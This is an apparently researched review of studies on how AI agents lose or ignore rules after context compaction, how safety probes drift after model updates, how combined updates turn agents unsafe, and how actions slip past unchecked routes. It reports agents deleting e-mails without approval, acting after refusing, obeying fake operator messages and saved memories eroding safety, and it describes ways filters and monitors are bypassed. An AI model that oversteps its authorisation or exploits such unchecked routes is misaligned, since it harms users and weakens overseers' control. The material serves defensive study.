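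The most likely reason is that developers train models to refuse the second kind of request, so they refuse even when the rule is missing from their context. The overall 30 percent therefore depends on the mix of tasks. With the same models and summaries, a benchmark of only company rules would have given about 50 percent, and one of only general norms about 6 percent. This is a concern for companies because public safety tests mostly cover shared norms, while a firm's own rules often exist only in its agents' context.

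Salle and colleagues found a related pattern in 44 recorded sessions of real work with a coding agent, in each of which the harness compacted the history at least once. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before compaction, and a judge checked whether the next summary still conveyed each one. The summaries lost 19 percent of the constraints according to this judge, and 24.5 percent according to a second, stricter judge.

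Summaries lost only 6.2 percent of feature requirements, which specify what the agent should build. They lost 36.8 percent of the rules about what the agent should leave alone, such as "don't touch X", and 35.9 percent of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases. The sample is small, with only 39 instructions about how to work. The two judges disagreed about which of the latter two groups was lost more often, but both found that feature requirements were lost least often.

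One would expect this if summaries tend to keep whatever moves the work forward. It also makes the losses harder to repair, because an agent that forgets a feature can often find it again in the half-finished code, but a file the user wanted left alone looks like any other file.

Where a rule is stored also matters. In a separate test with three models, Chen delivered the same company rules through different channels. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness left untouched. This fits the boiler company's case, where the general ban outlasted the supervisor's remark.

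*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by replaying recorded sessions from two existing agent frameworks. It placed the same rule in either protected text or an ordinary early message, and increased the amount of other material competing for space. The protected rule always reached the model. The ordinary message sometimes vanished and sometimes came through in a weaker form. For example, "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" might become "clean up artifacts when appropriate". A weakened rule may be harder to spot than a missing one, because someone who searches the summary for a rule about deletion will still find one. The original recordings never used more than about 11 percent of the available space, so the replay shows what these frameworks do when space runs short, but not how often that happens.

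### Ten compactions in a row

Long tasks can involve many compactions, and the harness can lose a rule in any of them. Salle and colleagues studied this on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message states three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A judge model checked every summary for each rule, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of a person who labelled 110 summaries.

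On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. That is a steep loss, but it is slower than the first compaction would suggest. If every compaction removed the same share of the remaining rules, that share would be 0.92 / 3, or about 31 percent. The expected number missing after ten compactions would then be

3 × (1 − 0.693¹⁰) ≈ 2.92.

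So almost nothing should be left by the tenth summary, yet on average 1.07 rules were.

One reason is that the models differ so much. Across all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. An average over such different models doesn't follow the pattern of any one of them. Suppose half the runs lost 60 percent of their remaining rules at every compaction and the other half lost 1.3 percent. The average loss at the first compaction would be 0.92 rules, as in the experiment. By the tenth, the first half would have lost almost all their rules and the second half about 0.37, for an average of 1.68. The average loss grows more slowly over time because the runs that lose rules quickly soon have almost none left.

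The runs that reach a tenth compaction are also a selected group, but this selection has the opposite effect. With the lowest threshold for compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the study's benchmarks, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5 times, so the models that lose the most rules are overrepresented among the later summaries. In the invented example, if forgetful runs made up three fifths of those that reached the tenth compaction, the average would be 1.95 instead of 1.68, close to the real figure. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 may therefore come from a change in which models are averaged, rather than from rules disappearing within a run.

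Differences between rules and between summaries probably matter too. Once a model has copied a rule into a section of its summary headed "Instructions", it may well keep copying that section into later summaries. If so, rules are most likely to be lost at the first compaction, and a harness that checked only the first summary would catch a good share of the losses. Anyone planning such a check would want the curve for each model separately, and for single runs followed from start to finish.

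Chen found that actual behaviour deteriorated faster, with violations rising from 0 to 78 percent over four rounds of compaction. The tight summaries and the forbidden request at the end may each explain some of the difference.

### Why estimates of survival differ

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 17 percent of rules survive compaction on average, far below the 81 percent in the recorded coding sessions. Both studies asked a language model whether a summary still contained the rule, but they differed in nearly everything else.

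Wang and colleagues studied "side constraints", which they define as instructions that can be removed without changing the goal of the task, such as "Show me the draft before sending anything". The coding sessions also included feature requirements, which are closer to the goal itself. Excluding these requirements raises the loss in the sessions from 19 to 26 percent, so the difference in definition explains only a little of the gap.

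The test conditions account for more. By default, Wang and colleagues put a single rule in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens and never repeated it. Their chat histories joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so a rule in the first could look like a leftover from an unrelated chat, even though it explicitly applied to the rest of the session. Most of the summarizers were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of them are weaker than the leading commercial models. The researchers also tested two methods that don't write summaries, and these kept almost none of the rules.

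Rule survival varied widely with the conditions. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, it reached about 90 percent on one type of material. Most summarizers kept the rule more often when it came near the end, when the user repeated it or when the user called it important. GPT-5.4-mini, the one proprietary model in the study, kept from 6.7 to 98 percent of the rules, depending on the material.

Other results also show poor survival, so the low figure should not be dismissed as an artefact. Few rules survived in long research sessions that had not been stitched together. Of 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, no summarizer kept more than 28.6 percent. The 17 percent also falls within the range for leading models. The ProgramBench averages imply that a typical summary kept 83 percent of the rules when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it, 41 percent for GPT-5.4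 and 9 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex.

There is probably no general rate at which rules survive summarization. A company that wants to know its own rate would have to test its own rules in its own harness, at the session lengths its staff use. The test needs only some old sessions and a count of the rules that appear in the summaries.

### Rules that fade without being deleted

A model can stop following a rule even if the rule never leaves its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) ran 12 models through a scripted session of debugging a web application. At the second turn, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as quoting an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Between 3 and 23 turns later, a request for a long report tested all eight at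 once.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25, but it quoted the incident number every time. No compaction had taken place. Even the longest sessions in the study reached only about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, and warns that security rules are mostly prohibitions. The evidence for such a general claim is thin. Only four of the models have separate results for each rule, and the decay is mainly in the rule about bullet points. Mistral also started using forbidden code blocks, but it followed the other three prohibitions in at least 87 percent of trials. Qwen 3.5 followed the rule about bullet points less and less, but it also left out a required closing tag in more than half the trials from the start.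 Nemotron's results on bullet points fluctuated without a clear trend. Decay is not inevitable, since Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials.

The cause is also unsettled. Gamage favours dilution, in which the rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. But copying could also explain the results. A model that has quoted an incident number in every reply can copy its earlier replies, whereas avoiding bullet points leaves nothing to copy. Once the model uses a bullet point, it can copy that too. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, and that nobody yet knows whether a rule such as "never reveal API keys" would fade at the same rate as a rule about bullet points.

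Deletion and dilution call for somewhat different precautions. A harness can detect a deleted rule by comparing the summary with the original rules. This check misses dilution because the rule's text is still there, so the problem shows only in the agent's behaviour. Restating the rule is a sensible remedy for both. Compaction might help against dilution, since a rule that survives into a short summary has less text around it.

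Chen tried to rule out dilution by giving GLM the full history without compacting it, and the model never broke the rule. This result shows that dilution didn't cause the violations in that experiment. But the history was only 5,900 tokens long, so the result is weak evidence about a session of 100,000 tokens, where dilution and compaction could occur together.

An agent can also violate a limit it has just stated. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four of them, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, objected and then used their tools anyway. In one recorded case, an agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code to delete the record.

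Yu and colleagues call this "safety drift", but compaction and long context are unlikely causes because the episodes lasted at most ten turns. Their explanation is that the harness treated the refusal as ordinary text and kept prompting for the next step. If so, the remedy is to make a refusal end the task. The study is a small pilot with four tasks and one episode per model and condition. It also counted any tool use after a refusal as a failure, even if the agent only read a file. These limitations make it better evidence that safety drift can happen than of its frequency.

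### Lost rules and broken rules

For a lost rule to do harm, the summary has to omit it, a situation has to arise in which it matters, and the model has to do the forbidden thing of its own accord. Chen guaranteed the second condition by making the forbidden request every time, but in ordinary work such a request may never come.

Salle and colleagues did not control any of the three. Their main text says that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not explain why agents start to cheat. Their more detailed count supports this for only one of three models. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of these it did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 or so of about 1,400 steps. The two GPT models together broke a rule in 21 runs, but only one of these runs had a violation before the first compaction. In 15 of the other 20,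 the rule that the agent broke was missing from the latest summary.

The GPT models' summaries drop most rules nearly every time, so most violations would follow a dropped rule even if the two were unrelated. To allow for this, the researchers took runs with no violations before the first compaction and looked at each rule after each compaction. Before the next compaction, agents broke 23 of 3,940 dropped rules (0.6 percent) and 3 of 1,040 surviving ones (0.3 percent). Dropped rules therefore accounted for 23 of the 26 violations, compared with the roughly 21 expected if dropping a rule made no difference, because there were so many more of them.

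The recorded coding sessions show a similarly weak difference in the same direction. Of the constraints that became relevant again after compaction, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped and 26 of the 137 that it had kept. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Neither difference is statistically significant, but violations were so rare that a real doubling of the risk could easily have gone undetected, so these results don't show that lost rules are harmless.

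Santos-Grueiro found no effect on behaviour either. In 90 trials with five models, including some where the rule was missing or damaged, no agent proposed an unsafe action. The final requests in his scenarios were neutral, such as "finish the cleanup", so an agent would have had to come up with the forbidden action by itself.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues, based on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's e-mail, falls between these extremes. An agent reviewed an inbox and suggested messages to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted e-mails without approval afterwards.

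The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted e-mails in 28 of those (37 percent). When the summary kept the instruction, the agent deleted e-mails in 2 of 25 sessions (8 percent). The 37 percent rate is close to Chen's 38 percent, although nobody asked this agent to do anything forbidden. But the task was already about deleting e-mails, so the forbidden action was the obvious next step. Lost rules may be most dangerous when an instruction to wait is the only thing keeping an agent from finishing its task.

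Restoring the instruction reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. When the user repeated it in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one reported case, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam messages. The agent then had two conflicting descriptions of its task, and restoring the instruction didn't correct the one in the summary.

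### Keeping the rule out of the summary

Rules can be kept out of compaction, a remedy Chen calls "constraint pinning". The harness stores each rule separately, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains it. With pinning, none of the seven models broke a rule in any episode. The pinned text took up only about 47 tokens in a history of 10,000 or more. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious either. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as e-mailing a colleague, compared with 90 percent when the rule was only in the ordinary context.

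Pinned rules can run out of room. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases in which trusted rules competed for limited space. With ordinary pinning, the system continued in 25 of them with an incomplete set of rules and gave no warning. When the harness checked beforehand whether all the rules would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases. Stopping interrupts the assistant's work, but it lets the company know that something is wrong.

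A pinned rule is still only text, so the model has to decide whether to believe it. When agents received a fake operator message stating that the pinned rules no longer applied, they broke the rules in 17 percent of Chen's episodes. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from within the conversation reduced this to 10 percent. Chen argues that a complete solution needs a separate channel for the operator's authority. For this reason, some designs keep constraints outside the conversation as signed data.

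Recognising which rules to pin may be the hardest part. Chen's method can protect only rules that the harness can quote, so it misses those that people take for granted. Wang and colleagues tested automatic recognition by having a small model read every user message and copy any constraints into a separate list, which the harness added to the summary. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the rules. On questions with two answers, agents chose the one that followed the rule 93 to 96 percent of the time, up from about 54 percent with the summary alone, which is little better than guessing.

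The researchers had written those rules themselves as clear instructions. The small model read only what users typed, so it would have missed a rule in a document or a tool's output. The boiler company supervisor's remark about repair firms only explained what an existing rule meant, so a program looking for instructions could easily miss it.

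## Experiments on components that change out of step

A safeguard usually comes to depend on another component because an engineer designed it around how that component behaved. The engineer tests the two together once. The safeguard now needs that behaviour to stay the same, but nobody writes this requirement into a specification. The boiler company's filter, for example, needed customer numbers to have eight digits. When the database team changed the format, its tests checked that every customer had a unique number, and they passed. The filter's tests also passed, because they used old sample e-mails. Only a test of the old filter on the new numbers would have failed, and neither team had one.

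Leveson called this asynchronous evolution. In 2026, several researchers reproduced it in experiments. Some kept a monitor fixed while changing the model it watched, and others combined updates that were each safe alone.

### A fixed monitor on a changing model

Some developers monitor a model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe scores each prompt for harmfulness, and the system flags any prompt whose score reaches a threshold. A probe takes less compute than a second model that checks the first, but each probe is fitted to one model's activations.

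Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested what happens when a company replaces the model but keeps the probe. They trained probes on public models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same prompts through a later version of each model without changing the probe. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates, testing two of the updates with a second set of prompts.

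The rate of false alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by about 95 percent in one. The largest rise, from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, came when an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The fall, which followed an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2, was more dangerous because the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also dropped, from 73.8 to 36.5 percent.

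The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common measure of classifier performance, would not have detected any of this. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the prompts are ranked, not on the threshold. In all 18 comparisons, it changed by less than 0.006.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold now flags every harmless prompt whose old score was at least 1.03, which is 15 percent of them. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. In a test whose predictions Shire and Kim had recorded in advance, the new mean and spread together accounted for the change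 in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, compared with 46 for the mean alone.

The probes did catch more harmful prompts in those ten comparisons, but the increase in false alarms may still be unsafe, because people who see fifteen times as many alerts may well start to approve them by reflex.

The overall count probably overstates the risk for a typical company, because companies mostly deploy instruction-trained models. Only two of the eight comparisons that began with an instruction-trained model crossed one of the limits (a doubling or a halving of false alarms), compared with nine of the ten that began with a base model. The two groups also differed in how the model received its prompts, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference. However, Shire and Kim cite a separate study of two other model families that also found smaller shifts when the model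 had already been instruction-trained.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that updates can damage the ranking too. Duan trained probes for four purposes on two small models and then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run, did little harm, with AUC falling by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of 840 tests. After fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, AUC fell that far in 43 to 54 percent of tests, depending on the method, and about one probe in seven became too poor to use. Probes for personal data degraded most, which is a problem for a company whose main rule concerns customer data.

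These percentages come from fewer independent cases than the total of 2,520 tests suggests. Duan tested five versions of each probe at six depths in each model, but the fine-tuned results come from only four training runs per model. Shire and Kim also fine-tuned a model, and their median fall in AUC was 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037 for the same method. They could not explain the gap. One reason may be that they reported results from the depth where each probe had worked best, while Duan included all six depths.

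Training a model to be safer can disturb its monitor more than other training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions or on safety examples. After 25 steps, the false alarm rate was typically off its target by a factor of about 1.6 with the ordinary instructions and about 10 with one of the safety sets. They trained only one copy for each set and length of training, so the factors could differ in a repeat. Still, the result suggests that a team working on the model's behaviour can make another team's monitor less accurate without changing the monitor itself.

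The information that a probe needs usually survives an update. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models regained a median of 98 percent of their lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that takes less work, a mathematical map that translates the new activations back into the old ones. It fixed all 111 damaged probes, though Duan counted a probe as fixed if it regained half of its lost AUC. Shire and Kim tried such maps without changing the threshold. With one kind of map, the false alarm rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another in 13 of 27.

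Resetting the threshold worked better. The company runs 1,000 saved harmless prompts through the new model and picks the score that flags 1 percent of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tried this, the false alarm rate returned to within 2 percent of its target. Detection did not always recover. In the case with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 35 percent of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40 percent before the update.

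Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reported a far larger failure. They simulated model updates by adding random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. The AUC of their classifier for toxic comments fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, and the classifier made 72 percent of its mistakes with high confidence. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

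The noise may also have been much larger than they describe. They put it at about 2 percent of the embedding's length, but their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of roughly 900 coordinates of an embedding whose length is 1. This makes the noise about 0.02 × √900 = 0.6 times as long as the embedding. Noise that large would probably defeat any classifier. The experiments with real updates found more orderly shifts, which a retrained probe or a new threshold could largely correct.

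None of these experiments tested a filter that reads text. Duan points out that such filters are easier to carry over to a new model because they don't read its activations. They can still depend on how the model writes. If a new model put a space after the fourth digit of every customer number, the boiler company's filter would miss even the old eight-digit numbers.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is more directly exposed because fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the refusal behavior. Shire and Kim cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training. A monitor's stability is poor evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests. Duan's most stable probe was the one for refusals, but its stability shows only that the probe could still tell harmful prompts from others.

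### Updates that are unsafe only together

A company can catch a stale monitor by retesting it after each update. Zhang and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which each update passes its test but the agent becomes unsafe only when several are active together.

Their example of Bob shows how reviewers can miss this. Bob can use a new bank account only when updates to the prompt and the memory are both active. Whoever added him to the authorised group assumed that the list of accounts wouldn't change, and whoever added the account, at "BoA" (presumably Bank of America), assumed that the group wouldn't change. Bob's access doesn't break the written rule. It is a failure only because somebody meant to keep him away from that account, and neither the prompt nor the memory records that intention.

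Zhang and colleagues tested whether updates combine like this by using existing self-improvement methods to generate changes to an agent's memory, prompts, skills (saved procedures that the agent can reuse) and tools. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For each request, they paired updates to two different components and made the usual four runs, with neither update, each one alone, and both. A case was eligible only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its job with each update alone. They counted a failure with both updates only if the record of the agent's actions showed that the combination caused it.

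They did this on three benchmarks, which simulate workplaces and have set criteria for unsafe behaviour.

| Benchmark | Cases run | Eligible | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The experiments also tested three updates at once on two of the benchmarks, which takes eight runs per case. In 15 of 138 eligible cases on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 on Agent Security Bench, the agent was safe with each update alone and with every pair but unsafe with all three, so testing every pair would have missed the problem.

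Zhang and colleagues' failure rates can't be used to estimate how often this happens in deployed systems, which was not the aim of their study. All the AgentDojo cases were variants of one request, a refund calculation. Every pair combined the same new tool with either the one memory update or one of nine prompt updates, so there were only ten distinct pairs. The 22 failures could come from a few bad pairs that recurred across similar requests. On Agent-SafetyBench, two failures in 11 are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 52 percent.

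The low rate on Agent Security Bench could also reflect chance, because language models behave somewhat differently from run to run. If an agent had a 1.5 percent chance of doing something unsafe in any run, regardless of which updates were active, about 1.5 percent of eligible cases would look like failures of combination. Inspecting the agent's actions gives some protection against this mistake. Repeating each run several times would test for it more directly, but the paper reports no repeats. The experiments also used only one model, and a stronger or weaker one might react differently to the same updates.

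On AgentDojo, 443 of the 600 cases were ineligible because the original agent was unsafe, or because one update alone made it unsafe or less useful. The paper doesn't report how many cases were ineligible for each reason. If single bad updates were common, reviewing each change by itself would still be the most productive place to start.

### How fast the combinations multiply

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues count the ways to choose items from at least two types of component, with at most one item from each type. For every group of two or more types, one multiplies the numbers of items and then adds up the products. With three types that have n₁, n₂ and n₃ items, the total is

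N = n₁n₂ + n₁n₃ + n₂n₃ + n₁n₂n₃.

An agent with ten memories, ten prompts or skills and ten tools therefore has 100 + 100 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,300 possible combinations. One new memory adds 120 more, of which 10 pair it with a prompt or skill, 10 pair it with a tool and 100 include both. Someone who used to review one change now has 120 combinations to consider, and each may be safe for one request and unsafe for another.

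The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of types. A fourth type with ten items would bring the total to 14,600. That count is still low because it leaves out interactions between items of the same type, such as two memories. If any of the 30 items in the first example could combine with any others, there would be more than a billion combinations. The items in most of them would be unrelated, so a practical check has to find the few combinations whose items might interact.

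### A monitor for combinations

Zhang and colleagues' monitor keeps a map of items that might interact. A link on this map can join more than two items, so the map is a hypergraph. When an update arrives, the monitor searches only the part of the map near the changed item and proposes new links. A smaller language model then discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor tracks which items become active. If every item in a link is active for the same action, the monitor runs a safety check before the action takes effect and blocks the action if the check fails.

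| Benchmark | Failures without the monitor | Failures with it | Actions checked | Added time per task | Added time if every action is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 2 (1.27%) | 33.6% | 32.5 s | 103.9 s |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 | 20.1% | 28.1 s | 139.5 s |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 1 (0.08%) | 24.6% | 19.8 s | 80.5 s |

Checking every action left one failure in total, so the monitor did nearly as well in a fifth to a third of the time. Two existing methods that test updates before installing them left 12 and 14 failures. This would be expected if some combinations become active only after the tests.

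The main weakness of this experiment is that the safety check used the same criteria the researchers had used to identify the failures. The results therefore show that the monitor ran the check at nearly all the right moments, but not that a company could write a check good enough to recognise the danger. In Bob's case, the check would have to include a rule that he shouldn't use the new account. If someone had already written that rule down, the agent might not have needed the monitor.

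It is also unclear how much the monitor reduces the agents' usefulness. With the monitor, agents achieved the goal in 54.5 to 63.3 percent of eligible cases, slightly more than when the system checked every action, but the paper gives no comparable figure for agents without one. An extra 20 to 30 seconds would hardly matter for the boiler company's emails, but it might matter to a customer waiting on the phone.

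### Agents that rewrite themselves

The self-improvement methods in these experiments let an agent revise its own memory, prompts, skills and tools as it works, so people may not know that something has changed, as they would after installing an update. Suppose the boiler company's assistant finds that deliveries succeed more often when the courier has the customer's door code, and saves this as a lesson. The lesson is true, and it is an improvement by the measure the assistant uses, but no reviewer sees it. Rasmussen thought that pressure for results pushes human work towards the limits of safety. A system that keeps whatever completes more tasks could move in the same direction without pressure from a manager.

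Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such unintended changes "misevolution". They found that some agents' safety training weakened as the agents accumulated memories. Agents also introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. Misevolution occurred even in agents built on Gemini-2.5-Pro, then one of the leading models, so a capable model is not enough to prevent it.

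Accumulated memories might cause constraint erosion even when every rule stays in the context. Dozens of saved examples in which ignoring the spirit of a rule went well could outweigh a single statement of that rule. If so, restating the rule may help less than it does after compaction removes it, and someone would also have to clean up the memories.

Items of the same type can also be harmful in combination. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Yan and others in which individually harmless saved experiences weakened an agent's safety when they were active together. In another, by Shang and others, individually harmless skills together made an agent perform worse. The 1,300 combinations counted earlier include no combinations of same-type items, and neither do the links in the monitor's map, which always join at least two types of component.

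### The claim that safety always vanishes

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim about self-improving agents. It argues that a society of agents that keeps improving itself while cut off from people cannot remain as safe as it was at the start. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and "anthropic safety" in the paper's full title means safety by human standards, not the company Anthropic.

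In their mathematical model, the agents produce a number of texts in each round and then train on those texts alone. An ideal distribution, π\*, gives every possible text the probability it should have under human safety standards. The society counts as isolated if its next state depends only on its present state, Θₜ, and not on any new information about π\*. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then gives

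I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ).

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much the state of the agents reveals about human standards.

The inequality is correct, but it rules out only an increase in the information, which may also stay the same. A society that got better at chess and left its safety training alone would satisfy the inequality without losing anything. Having information about human standards is also different from obeying them. A model that reliably did the opposite of what people wanted would carry just as much information about their wishes as one that obeyed them.

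To show an actual decline, Wang, Li and colleagues add an argument about sampling. If the agents give a certain kind of safe reply with probability p, the chance that it never appears among N texts is (1 − p)ᴺ. Among 1,000 texts, a reply with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37 percent chance of never appearing, while a reply with a probability of one in a hundred has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance. They then assume that when nothing similar to a reply appears in a round, the expected probability of that reply shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term, which means that rare safe replies tend to become rarer.

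That assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The argument also applies only once some safe replies have become rare, and the formal result is that isolated societies "typically" degrade, which is much weaker than "always". The assumption also applies equally to safe and harmful replies. In a society that starts out well trained, harmful replies would be among the rarest, so the same process could eliminate them.

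Their measure of safety causes another problem. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ π\*(z) log(π\*(z) / P(z)),

where P(z) is the probability that the agents produce text z. This number grows when agents neglect any reply that the ideal includes, even if they replace it with something harmless. Suppose the ideal uses four harmless replies equally often. One society gives the first reply 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent. Another gives each of the four 20 percent of the time and says something harmful in the remaining 20 percent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 2.1 for the boring society and 0.2 for the harmful one. Growing divergence is therefore not enough to show that a society is becoming dangerous.

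These assumptions support the claim that a society cut off from people cannot learn a standard it did not start with, such as a new law on personal data. Such a society also has no outside source to correct a mistake that all its members share. The broader claim that safety always vanishes doesn't follow from these assumptions.

The observations from Moltbook don't support the stronger claim. Wang, Li and colleagues describe striking conversations, including one in which agents founded a lobster religion called Crustafarianism, but they don't count how often agents objected to such things or behaved normally. They also don't show that these agents trained on one another's posts, which is the process their theory describes.

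Their experiment is closer to the theory. They ran two self-improving systems on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for 20 rounds. One retrained the model and the other accumulated memories. To measure safety, they attacked the agents with prompts designed to defeat safety training. In the system that retrained, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the system that accumulated memories, resistance to the attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness declined faster.

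Safety did get worse in both systems, but two systems built on one small model can't show that it always will. The experiment also had no comparison group that received human corrections, so the decline may have come from the retraining or the memories themselves, and a society in regular contact with people might have declined just as much.

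## Replayed traces and the actions that no check sees

A company can keep every rule in its agent's context and every filter up to date and still lose data through a route that has no filter, such as the boiler company's courier form. Computer security specialists described the general problem more than fifty years ago, while trying to stop people who shared a computer from reading one another's files.

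### A check on every action

The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share the same machines. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's solution, the "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

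The second requirement is now known as complete mediation. Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides about their paper, states it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

Anderson's example of a system that failed the test was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for essential functions such as input and output, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Anderson accepted that designers might exempt some programs from the check if those programs counted as part of the security apparatus, so they too had to be tamper-proof and small enough to test. GCOS III and its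 supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

For a harness, complete mediation means that every e-mail, form, file change, saved note and message to another agent that could break a rule must pass a check. Anything exempt must be as trustworthy as the check itself.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people don't notice unwanted access paths during normal use, because normal users don't try improper ones. Agents complicate this a little. The boiler company's assistant uses the courier's form every day, and each successful delivery looks like evidence that the tool works. Testing is limited too, because, as Anderson pointed out, a system's security is still unknown after a team of friendly attackers fails to break into it.

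Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the principles had become staples of security practice but that complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is probably partly because checking every access makes a system less efficient. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), running the operating system with unrestricted access was the most efficient design on the hardware of the time.

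### How a route ends up without a check

A route that no check covers can arise without an attacker or even a careless engineer. The examples below are invented, so they show how this can happen but not how often.

The most common case may be a channel that someone adds after the check is finished, as with the courier tool. Less obviously, a change in the system's internal structure can also create a channel. Suppose the boiler company splits its assistant in two, so that one agent reads customer files and the other writes the replies. The messages between them form a new channel, and the e-mail filter doesn't run on it.

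Exemptions made for testing can also remain in place after the test ends. Suppose an engineer wants to send 50,000 practice e-mails to an internal address and exempts the test account from the filter so that blocked messages don't interrupt the run. Nobody removes the exemption afterward. A year later, a colleague who needs an account for service reminders finds this one already set up and uses it to e-mail real customers. Under Anderson's rule, the account would have been on the list of things to inspect.

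A company may keep an old interface running because one client still needs it. For example, it may move its outgoing mail to a new server with a better filter but keep the old server for a large housing association that can only receive messages in the old format. Any tool that still has the old server's address will keep sending mail through it, bypassing the new filter, and will report no error.

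Delegation can create another route around a restriction. The assistant starts a sub-agent to draft answers to a batch of complaints and shares its own login so that the sub-agent can look up orders. The instruction to draft replies without sending them is in the assistant's context, but the login doesn't enforce it, so the sub-agent can do whatever the login permits. Anderson described a similar weakness in operating systems, whose services ran with full privileges for any program that called them and usually couldn't identify the caller. The fix was to restrict a service to the permissions of the user it was working for. Here, the sub-agent would need a separate login that can read orders but not send e-mail.

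A check can also be on the right route and still fail to decide on some actions. For example, a large firm's agents might take two million actions a day. Each action waits briefly for the check, and if no answer comes in time, the harness lets the action pass to avoid keeping customers waiting. If the check times out on 0.5 percent of actions, 10,000 actions a day go unchecked, while the firm's dashboard would show the check working 99.5 percent of the time. The unchecked actions may also be riskier than average, since a long message full of customer records takes longer to scan.

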